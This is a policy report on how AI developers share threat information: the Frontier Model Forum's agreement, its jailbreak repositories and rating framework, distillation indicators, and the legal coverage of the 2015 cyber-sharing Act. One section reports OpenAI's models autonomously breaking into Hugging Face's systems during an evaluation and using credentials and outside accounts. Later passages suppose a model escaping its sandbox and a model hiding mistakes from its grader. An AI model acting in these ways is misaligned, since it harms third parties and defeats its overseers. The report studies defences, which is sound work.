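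Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues came closer to measuring what a community adds. In March 2020, a security specialist at Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that published a free blocklist of websites exploiting the pandemic. More than 4,000 people and organizations joined within about three months. The researchers openly joined to observe how it worked.

Of the 738 users whom the coalition admitted to its main group for submitting indicators, only 47 sent any, and ten of those sent 90% of the total. This apparent free-riding did little harm, because the list was free to everyone and extra readers took nothing away from the contributors. Many members probably had nothing to send. The coalition had more trouble sustaining enthusiasm. Activity peaked about a week and a half after it began, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day.

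Volunteers checked submissions by hand at first, but the coalition later accepted a site automatically only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had flagged it. Only about 5% of the sites users submitted reached the blocklist. The rule kept mistakes low, but it meant the coalition mostly published what security companies already knew. Commercial firms supplied the great majority of the list. Between 1.4% and 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19.

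The researchers then checked whether existing defenses, such as browser warnings or the companies that register web addresses, had already acted against each site when it appeared on the list. These defenses had acted against 58.4% of all the sites but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community therefore added most on the subject it had formed to cover. But only about one to three of every hundred listed sites were pandemic-related sites that existing defenses had not yet acted against.

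This is a reason for an AI center to concentrate on attacks that general security companies are unlikely to notice, such as jailbreaks and distillation. If its analysts accept only reports of attacks that several outside tools already recognize, they will reject the reports members most need. CISA's free exchange had a related problem, in that it shared a lot of information but little of it was relevant, and it lost most of its participants after 2020.

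### Trusted groups are harder to measure

None of these researchers could see the exchanges that matter most to frontier developers, in which a few people who know one another discuss an attack in confidence. Li and colleagues had only the ThreatExchange data that members shared broadly, and companies can keep their most sensitive warnings to a narrower circle. Even so, one ThreatExchange feed listed about 944,000 files as malicious, and almost none of them appeared in the other seven file feeds. In a sample of these files, 37% were missing from VirusTotal, and another 50% were in its records but no scanner had flagged them. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the files may have targeted Facebook specifically. That would make the feed very useful to Facebook and perhaps to other social networks, though some of the files could be harmless and mislabeled.

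The best evidence on trusted groups comes from a 2020 paper by Bouwman and colleagues, who interviewed 14 security professionals. Nine of them used information from sharing communities. A team leader at an oil and gas company said sector networks quite often delivered news earlier than its paid vendors, and some others also reported getting certain information sooner from groups they trusted. A bank analyst was less impressed with the quality, because peers at other banks have time to send only a few indicators or a short note. An analyst at another bank said one trusted community sent so many emails that the team tended to ignore them.

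The interviewees seldom worried about what their sources missed. They cared more about false alarms, which take up analysts' time. A small group that shares a little accurate information might suit them better than a large feed. But all 14 worked for organizations that could afford expensive vendors, and 11 were in the Netherlands and three in Japan. None of their accounts included a count of attacks prevented.

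A center for AI developers could collect better evidence with little effort. After each alert, it could ask all members whether they already knew of the threat, whether they then found traces of the attacker, and how long they took to act. If most members usually knew already, the center would have good reason to change what it sends.

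## The sharing agreement among frontier developers

Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has run an information-sharing agreement among six frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the companies have exchanged jailbreaks and other sensitive material, and that this has improved their defenses. But it has not published how many warnings the companies sent, how quickly the warnings arrived, or whether the recipients already knew the information in them.

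### What the six companies agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and asked it to set up secure channels for information about AI risks. An information-sharing agreement took another 20 months. The Forum announced it on March 28, 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and explained that it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers to settle what members could share and what legal protections they needed. All the members signed. Sharing is voluntary and covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

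During the negotiations, the Forum tried sharing less sensitive material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them. A leak would have done little harm because the work was meant for publication.

The agreement covers three categories of information. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that gets several companies' models to write malware. A *threat* is an attempt to get into a model or tamper with it. For example, a member might report the IP address of someone trying to copy a model's weights. A *capability of concern* is something dangerous a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help.

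Warnings about dangerous capabilities are probably the hardest for a company to send. A developer that finds such a capability in an unreleased model can't warn its rivals without revealing how far its research has got. The 2015 Act, which Congress wrote with ordinary cyber threats in mind, also may not protect the warning.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting intruders, and training a model to close a known safety gap. These limits go beyond the Traffic Light Protocol, but they are hard to enforce. If one developer sends a competitor a collection of jailbreaks, the competitor can train its model to resist them and then advertise the model to hospitals as the safest on the market. The first developer would have helped its competitor win customers, even though the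 competitor broke no rule.

The Forum's public summaries also leave out what happens to a member that breaks the rules or shares no information. Representatives of the six companies make up the board, so the Forum's staff would have to discipline a company that helps oversee them.

### The first year of sharing

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. None of these is a capability of concern, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has sent a warning about one, which is the kind that would do the most harm to the company that sends it.

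The repositories could be very useful because Birch can run a whole collection of jailbreaks against each new model before release and see which old attacks work again, whereas a single jailbreak lets it fix one weakness. A larger collection is also more dangerous, because a thief would get all the attacks at once.

Members also used the agreement to write guidance together on *dual-use prompts*, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus infects cells. The Forum produced documents on how models should answer such requests, along with data sets for testing the models. This work is slower than sharing the address of a criminal's server, but the results should stay useful for longer.

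The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and only its six members were taking part.

The brief the Frontier Model Forum published that month was mainly about how information sharing, incident reporting and *incident response* differ. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The affected company usually leads it, with help from outside lawyers, security firms and sometimes government agencies. The Forum warned that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't provide the staff to deal with them. It also argued that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, because hurried reports are unreliable. Two days later, in slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory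 incident reporting.

By November 2026, the Forum had a partial answer to the problem of describing jailbreaks in a standard way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out four scores for a jailbreak that helps with hacking:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of tasks it works for
- how easy it is to use
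- how easy it is to discover

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. With a rating, Alder could tell Birch that it has found a serious jailbreak before deciding who should see the exact text, though Birch would still need the details to build a defense. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, the scores won't help companies decide what to fix first. Executives from every member except Meta praised the framework in the announcement. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

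### Sharing signs of distillation

The best-documented use of the agreement concerns distillation. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary business customers.

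According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic found one network of intermediaries that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the distillation requests among unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another could replace it. A network that large could presumably hold accounts with several developers, so a pattern that one developer spots might help another find accounts it has missed.

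Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators, which could mean internet addresses, account details or patterns in the requests, with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help each other detect distillation. Bloomberg did not name Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as participants.

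Legal uncertainty may be holding this work back. Antitrust law is an obvious concern when competitors share information about which customers to cut off. In June, the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole (2026) added in *The AI Security Landscape* that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

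Distillation lets competitors catch up cheaply, so it is fair to ask whether it belongs in an agreement about public safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's accusation, argues that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that the danger is greater when a developer releases such a copy openly, because anyone can then misuse it. These are good reasons to treat distillation as a security problem, but developers also have a commercial motive to stop it. Blocking a fraudulent account protects both the public and the developer's revenue, so nobody can tell which motive was behind the decision.

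The commercial motive may explain why the companies cooperated. When a Chinese developer copies Claude, OpenAI and Google gain little from Anthropic's loss, because they face a stronger competitor too. The two-company example suggested that rivals would share most readily in this situation. Sharing information about distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would share as openly about an embarrassing fault in one of their own models.

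### Who told whom about the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so the two companies had to find each other by other means. This account comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's July statement and updates (2026), and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

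| Date | Who told whom | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It had also told law enforcement. | Company blog; report to the authorities |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. | Direct contact, as a customer |
| July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face that it had found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own models. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. | Direct contact between the companies |
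| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. | Company website |
| By July 28 | OpenAI had told a software maker about flaws its models had exploited, and was notifying the owners of other affected services. | Direct contact |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report. | Company website |

Direct contact worked well once OpenAI knew it had something to tell Hugging Face. The two companies compared evidence that same day and told the public the next. The delay came earlier, when both were investigating the same incident without knowing it. On July 17 OpenAI considered itself a possible victim, and it made the connection only after its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19.

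A shared center might have shortened that delay. When the companies compared findings on July 20, Hugging Face said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face had the name by July 16, a center they both belonged to could have passed it to OpenAI at least four days earlier, and OpenAI might have stopped the evaluations sooner.

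Hugging Face did not yet know whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim, so naming OpenAI on its blog, or even hinting at it, could have accused the wrong company. A restricted channel suits this kind of evidence because the company that needs it can see it without exposing it to others who might misread it.

No sharing channel would have helped with the earliest warning sign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its models on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The incident was arguably a near miss at that point, and the Forum considers near misses well suited to voluntary sharing. But OpenAI's staff would have had to recognize that the incident might interest other companies before sharing it.

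The incident also fits the Forum's definition of a capability of concern, which includes a model's ability to hack and to act on its own. OpenAI therefore had a private way to warn five other developers, some of which presumably run similar tests. Neither company mentioned the Forum in its July statements, and there is no public record of what the other members heard or when.

Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on July 24 that OpenAI was under growing pressure to publish a fuller account. Even a perfect warning to five competitors would not have satisfied people outside the agreement. In OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Six companies sharing in private do better than one, but Delangue wanted open collaboration with access for every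 defender, which the agreement doesn't offer.

OpenAI published preliminary findings five weeks before its technical report and added to them as it learned more. By July 28, it had found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. The first statement was incomplete but still gave defenders a good deal of useful information. On deadlines, the Forum is right that a full explanation takes time, but companies can send a useful first notice within days if nobody expects it to be complete.

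### How it compares with an ISAC

The Forum does some of what an ISAC does, for a much smaller group and with much less money.

| | Finance and electricity centers | The Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | FS-ISAC had 113 employees and $50.9 million in revenue in 2024 | $3 million in revenue in fiscal 2025, for all of the Forum's work |
| Watch | E-ISAC staffs a desk around the clock | None announced |
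| Format | STIX records sent over TAXII | No machine-readable format announced; a rating scale for cyber jailbreaks |
| Members | More than 5,000 firms in FS-ISAC | Six |
| Government link | FS-ISAC has liaisons at CISA; E-ISAC works with the Department of Energy | Members deal with agencies separately; the Forum is exploring a link of its own |
| Published measures | Size and finances, with a few examples of alerts that helped | Size and finances, with general statements that sharing helped |

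Money is the clearest difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $3 million, which has to pay for information sharing as well as work on biological risks, cybersecurity and companies' safety policies. At FS-ISAC's spending per employee, that would support about seven people. Staffing one desk day and night takes at least five, because a week has 168 hours, so the Forum could not run a watch like E-ISAC's without dropping most of its other work.

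The agreement may not need a round-the-clock watch desk yet. The security teams of its six members can phone one another, and guidance on dual-use prompts can wait until morning, although news of an intruder trying to copy model weights has to go out at any hour. The members could easily afford a watch desk if they wanted one.

Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels to the government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department. These channels partly make up for the agreement's lack of a government link. But through each one, an agency sees only what one company chose to send, and officials have to notice for themselves when two companies are describing the same attacker.

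### The case for staying narrow

The Forum has deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that a short list of well-defined risks lets it bring together the people building defenses against them, and that those people will keep taking part only if what they receive is useful. Meserole likewise urged Congress to favor "signal rather than volume". The complaints about irrelevant indicators in CISA's free exchange support this view.

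That is a good argument for covering few subjects, but a less convincing one for having few members. A smaller developer might want the same jailbreak warnings as OpenAI, and sending them to one more company would not give the others more to read. The better reason to keep the group small is that each new member is another place from which a working jailbreak could leak.

Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new institutions, which he expected to be slower and less effective. He may well be right about the speed, but the Forum runs one of those existing channels and would be a natural rival to any new center.

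### Who is outside the agreement

The Forum's six members are all American. Non-members include Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), France's Mistral, and every Chinese developer, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When the Forum released its jailbreak framework in November 2026, all the executives it quoted came from existing members.

Technical ability is unlikely to be what keeps all of these companies out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. The other conditions may be harder to meet. As the Forum set them out in 2024, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

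- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to safety and society
- publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
- have a safety review that can delay or stop a model's release
- support outside evaluations and safety research
- commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years

These conditions give members some reason to trust a newcomer with dangerous information. They also make the companies with the weakest safety practices the least likely to receive a warning, though their users might benefit most from one. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on an xAI model, the agreement alone won't get the warning to xAI. A pilot program could warn non-members without changing the membership rules, for instance by giving them a description of each serious jailbreak but not the working text.

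The obstacle to sharing information with the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation is that members would not want to reveal how they detect it. But a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company's model it works on, so members might still want to warn those companies directly about a few very serious cases.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

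In May 2026 the Forum wrote that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across its members, but it gave no example of a weakness that a company had fixed or an attacker that a company had stopped. FS-ISAC's brief account of the 12 job applications at least describes an attack and the member's response.

The claim may be true. Security staff at six companies with similar models probably learn useful things from one another, and the Forum has good reasons to keep the details secret. But the claim comes from employees of a body that the six companies fund and oversee, and no inspector general reviews the agreement the way one reviews CISA's exchange. Without those reviews, few outsiders would have known how far participation in CISA's exchange had fallen. If sharing under the Forum's agreement fell in the same way, nothing the Forum now publishes would show it.

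The Forum could publish a few annual totals without helping attackers. These could include how many warnings members sent in each category, how many members sent at least one, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. In a group of six, even totals could reveal who sent a warning. If the Forum reported a single capability warning for a month in which only one member was testing a new model, everyone would know who had sent it. Annual figures would make the sender much harder to guess.

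## What the 2015 Act protects and what it leaves out

When one frontier developer warns another about an attack, the 2015 Act may protect both of them from lawsuits and antitrust claims, depending on what the warning contains. Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems, so it plainly covers the address of a server that steals passwords, but probably not the news that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Act has lapsed twice since October 2025, and it expires again on December 11, 2026.

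### Who may share, and what they may share

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the Act's central permission, any "non-Federal entity" may share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose with any other such entity or with the federal government. The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it can override a privacy statute that would otherwise forbid the disclosure.

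The U.S. Code defines non-federal entities to include companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. The Frontier Model Forum and its six members qualify. A privately owned foreign developer such as Mistral appears to qualify too, but one that a foreign government directs and controls might not.

The Act's *cyber threat indicator* takes in much more than addresses and file fingerprints. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), it is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

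- a security vulnerability
- a method of exploiting a vulnerability or defeating a security control
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious probing of a system for weaknesses
- a method of controlling someone else's system remotely
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

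Attack techniques therefore count as indicators. The word "necessary" limits what a company may send along with them. Alder can pass on the fake text message that fooled its engineer, but not the rest of the messages on the engineer's phone.

A *defensive measure* is something a company applies to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks the fake page. Congress excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems without their consent. Alder could share the blocking rule under the Act, but not a program that breaks into the attacker's server and wipes it.

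Both terms depend on the definition of a *cybersecurity threat*, which is an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. A *security vulnerability* is likewise a feature that could help someone defeat a control protecting a system or its information. Harm to people counts only if it results from an attack on a computer, which causes most of the difficulty for AI companies.

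The purpose test uses the same terms. If Alder sends Birch a description of a software flaw so that Birch can fix it, Alder is protecting an information system. If Alder sends the description to a hospital to win the hospital's business from Birch, Alder probably isn't protecting one. The Act has no rule for a company with both motives.

### Duties that come with sharing

Before sending an indicator, a company must check it for personal information or use software that removes such information. The company has to remove only information that it knows to be personal and that does not relate directly to a cybersecurity threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this more broadly as a requirement to remove personally identifiable information. Under the Act, Alder would delete the engineer's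 name but could leave in the phone number used to send the fake messages. If the evidence were a customer's conversation with a model, Alder would remove the customer's name and medical history and keep the wording that got past the safeguard.

Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

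The recipient must also guard the indicator against unauthorized access and obey any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label therefore has more force under the Act than it has by itself. If Birch posted Alder's TLP:AMBER+STRICT report on a public forum, Birch would break the Act's conditions and would presumably lose its protection from lawsuits over the post.

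### What a company gets in return

The protections differ according to who receives the information.

| Protection | When another company receives it | When the federal government receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the sharing | Courts must dismiss them promptly | The same, if the company uses an approved route |
| Antitrust claims | Exempt, within limits | The exemption concerns exchanges between private entities |
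| Public-records requests | These laws do not normally reach private companies | Exempt |
| Legal privilege and trade secrets | No rule that sharing preserves them | Sharing does not waive them |
| Use by regulators | No separate rule until a government body receives it | Barred for regulating lawful activity, with exceptions |

Under the U.S. Code, protection from lawsuits covers monitoring a system and sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, but not the breach itself. If thieves use the engineer's password to take customer data, the customers can still sue Alder for poor security, and the Act does not clearly bar them from using Alder's warning as evidence.

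The Act also does not fully protect a recipient that acts on a warning. It permits Birch to block a server from its own network, but the section on liability does not mention operating defensive measures. If the server also hosted an innocent business that lost sales and sued, Birch could cite the permission in its defense but could not demand a prompt dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes the protection more loosely, including protective actions among the activities shielded from liability.

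A company that sends indicators to the government electronically keeps its protection from lawsuits only if it uses the process run by DHS. The exceptions are follow-up discussion of an indicator already shared and messages from a regulated company to its federal regulator about a threat. On a plain reading, a frontier developer that emails a new indicator to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does not regulate it, acts lawfully but without that protection. A sharing center could help, because companies can exchange information among themselves and rely on the center to submit it to the government.

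The gap in legal privilege affects sharing between rivals more. A lawyer's confidential analysis of a break-in is normally privileged, so opponents in court cannot demand it, but showing it to an outsider can forfeit the privilege. The Act preserves the privilege when the outsider is the federal government. It has no such rule for a rival or a sharing center, so Alder's lawyer has good reason to share the technical facts but not the legal analysis.

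Agencies that receive an indicator must withhold it from the public. That is more protection than a private ANCHOR-CI meeting offers.

Regulators may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. The word "lawful" leaves some doubt about whether they may act on an indicator that reveals a violation. Agencies may use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules, much as reports to E-ISAC can influence standards for the power grid. Criminal investigators may use shared indicators in certain cases, including espionage and theft of trade secrets.

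### The antitrust exemption

Under the Act, private entities can exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other, without violating antitrust law, but only to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat or its effects. The exemption covers federal antitrust law and state laws that are consistent with it.

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also lists conduct that the Act does not permit, including price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotting, and exchanging price or cost information, customer lists, or information about "future competitive planning". Alder may tell Birch which server to block, but the Act does not protect it if it tells Birch which customers are thinking of leaving.

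The Act leaves existing contracts in force. If Alder has promised a business customer never to disclose the customer's prompts, that promise stands, although a court would have to reconcile it with the Act's bar on lawsuits over sharing. Duties to report incidents under other laws also remain.

Sharing is voluntary, and the Act doesn't let agencies attach conditions that would make it less voluntary. For example, CISA can't use the Act to require a company to send indicators in order to receive them. The Cyber Threat Alliance and others use that requirement against free-riders, and private centers can still impose it on their members.

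### Five reports an AI company might send

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of information. The classifications are an interpretation of the text, not a ruling by a court or agency.

| Information | Does it fit? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious address | Yes | It helps identify an attack on a computer system |
| A jailbreak | Arguable | What the defeated safeguard protects |
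| Accounts suspected of distillation | Arguable, and weaker for a list of customers | Whether there is more than a breach of consumer terms |
| A dangerous capability found in testing | No, though specific flaws the model finds can fit | An unused ability is not an action against a system |
| A near miss in training | Sometimes | Whether it involved a weakness in computer security |

A jailbreak is an indicator if the safeguard it defeats is a security control. A safeguard that stops a model from revealing one customer's files to another protects the confidentiality of information on a system, so a jailbreak that defeats it fits the definition well. The fit is less clear for a safeguard that stops a model from writing malware, because the systems it protects mostly belong to other people. A developer could argue that this safeguard still qualifies, because the definition refers to "an information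 system" without requiring it to be the company's own.

The argument is harder to make for a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen. The developer would have to claim that any jailbreak harms the integrity of the model itself, by making it behave in ways its operator forbids. A court might accept that, but security engineers normally use "integrity" to mean that nobody has tampered with the data or software, and a jailbreak leaves both unchanged.

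Even if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the antitrust exemption may not apply, because it requires a cybersecurity threat. The definition of a threat excludes any action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service or licensing agreement, and someone who types a jailbreak into a personal account may have done only that. Alder could then be safe from a customer's lawsuit over sharing the jailbreak but less safe from an antitrust claim.

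The same exclusion is a serious obstacle for reports of **distillation**, but its wording helps developers because it covers only actions that involve *solely* a breach of *consumer* terms. In the case Anthropic described in February 2026, the accounts were fraudulent and new ones replaced those it banned, which goes beyond a simple breach. A business that buys access in bulk will often have agreed to commercial rather than consumer terms.

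A developer would still have to show an unauthorized effort against the confidentiality or integrity of its system. It could argue that the model's abilities are confidential and that the copying extracts them a little at a time. The accused company would reply that the service provided every answer in exchange for payment. The form of the report also matters. An internet address used to run thousands of fake accounts looks like an indicator, but a spreadsheet of account holders looks like a customer list, and an agreement to refuse service to all of them could look like a boycott.

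The Act does not cover a **dangerous capability** that nobody has used, because it defines a cybersecurity threat as an action. It mentions weapons of mass destruction only when listing the purposes for which officials may use indicators they receive. Sharing information about an unreleased model may also come close to "future competitive planning," which the antitrust exemption does not cover.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, which their models had found, could help someone defeat encryption. Encryption is a security control, so the weaknesses appear to fit the Act's definition of a vulnerability. The two companies could probably have exchanged the mathematics under the Act, but an account of how capable the models were would probably have had much less protection.

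Whether a report on a near miss in training qualifies depends on what nearly happened. Suppose a model at Alder gets out of its closed test environment through a software flaw, and staff stop it before it reaches another company. A report on the flaw qualifies because the flaw is a vulnerability. A report on what the model did probably qualifies too, because the Act's definition of a threat refers to an action without requiring a human to take it. If the model instead learns in training to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it, other developers would want to know, since their own models might learn the same thing. But that report would probably not qualify, because the grading software is not obviously a security control.

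A company may still share information that the Act does not cover, if no other law or contract forbids it, but it must rely for protection on ordinary law and its agreement with the other members. For a frontier developer, this leaves the least protection for warnings about capabilities, which it already has good reason to withhold from rivals.

### A law that does not mention AI

The Congressional Research Service says that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence, and that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions when it renews the law. It made the same point in the November 2025 version of its briefing.

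The 2015 Act does not mention AI, but it covers attempts to steal model weights because they are information on a computer system. Adding "artificial intelligence" to the definition of an information system would not settle whether a model's refusal to discuss pathogens is a security control. To settle that, Congress would have to extend what a security control protects, for instance to include a model's safeguards against misuse. That extension would also widen the antitrust exemption and the immunity from lawsuits, because both depend on the same definitions.

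The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, released *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. GAO included better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options, which it did not present as recommendations.

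Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts told GAO uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to voluntarily share information about AI tools. It also reports GAO's finding that AI-specific threats are difficult to report under the Act, which predates generative AI. GAO mainly studied attackers who use AI and defenders who buy AI tools, so its evidence applies only indirectly to frontier developers exchanging jailbreaks, though those developers' lawyers face at least as much uncertainty over liability, and probably more.

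### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time. According to Bureaucracy Times, the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Congress ended each lapse with a short extension. A third extension, in a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

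Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act protects only what they shared before it. If the Act expired after Alder sent a warning on December 10 and before Birch sent back a new server address on December 14, the Act would still cover the warning but not the address.

Business groups want to end these short extensions. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) counted 35 groups in their coalition, which includes banks and utilities. They asked Congress to keep a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Trump administration also favors a long renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) explained that the groups chose the defense bill because Congress considers it must-pass legislation.

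Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if it bars federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people say, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have proposed a ten-year extension with no other changes.

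Paul's provision has little to do with server addresses or software flaws, and the definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. But the expiry dates give Paul leverage, because supporters of the Act need a new law and Paul does not. The Senate's defense bill failed a procedural vote on July 14, 2026, and the House passed its version on July 22. The long renewal was still stalled on November 23.

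The November elections may weaken Paul's position because Democrats won both chambers. However, Starks (2026) noted in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the outgoing Congress would first hold a final session. The December deadline falls in that session, while Paul still chairs the committee.

A renewal that changes only the date would give AI companies more time under the Act but leave every question about jailbreaks and distillation open, possibly until 2035. The Congressional Research Service points out that a shorter extension would let Congress see how the Act works alongside newer laws, such as a 2022 law that requires certain companies to report cyber incidents to the government. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to issue the rule for that law, and the White House was still reviewing the rule in November 2026.

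### How much difference a lapse makes

In a November 1 letter, the business groups warned that the speed of sharing among defenders depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, Bureaucracy Times reported. Daniel has argued for renewing the Act, so his remark is more credible than it would be from an opponent.

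It is still one person's impression. The Alliance requires members to contribute even when a federal law lapses, so a group without such a rule might see a larger drop. The groups were also writing about speed. During a lapse, a company could send just as many warnings but send each one later because a lawyer has to review it again. In the stolen-password example, Alder spent 75 minutes on legal review and removing identifying details, even with the Act in force.

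The groups have an interest in the outcome, since their members would keep legal protections that cost them nothing. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) gives them some support, finding that policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. But participation in CISA's free exchange fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, while every protection was in place. Legal protection may make companies willing to share, but it does not make the information they receive useful.

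The Congressional Research Service raised the more drastic possibility that exchanges between companies and even the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act's permissions. Daniel's remark suggests that no such collapse occurred in 2025. However, the two lapses are a weak test because one lasted six weeks and the other three days, and companies had reason to expect Congress to restore the protections.

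A long lapse could harm a new center more than an old one. Banks have exchanged warnings since 1999, 16 years before the Act, and their contracts and habits would survive without it. The founders of a center for AI companies would have to persuade each company's lawyers to approve a new agreement with its closest competitors, when the law might expire before anyone signed.

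## Competition law and sharing among AI developers

When a warning falls outside the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption, ordinary competition law governs whether a frontier developer can send it to a rival. In the United States, the main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Developers run little risk under Section 1 when they exchange attack indicators, but a great deal when they agree to delay a model. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about such delays, though it is easily mistaken for an argument about threat sharing.

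### How Section 1 applies to an exchange of information

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that prices rose, and the companies can't defend themselves by explaining their motives. Executives can go to prison for the worst of these agreements.

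Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. They compare competition under the agreement with what it would probably have been without the agreement, looking at innovation and quality as well as price. Courts usually apply this rule to exchanges of information. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that even exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive.

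Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on prices. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against 18 cardboard box makers that had told one another, on request, the latest price each had quoted to a particular customer. They had about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States.
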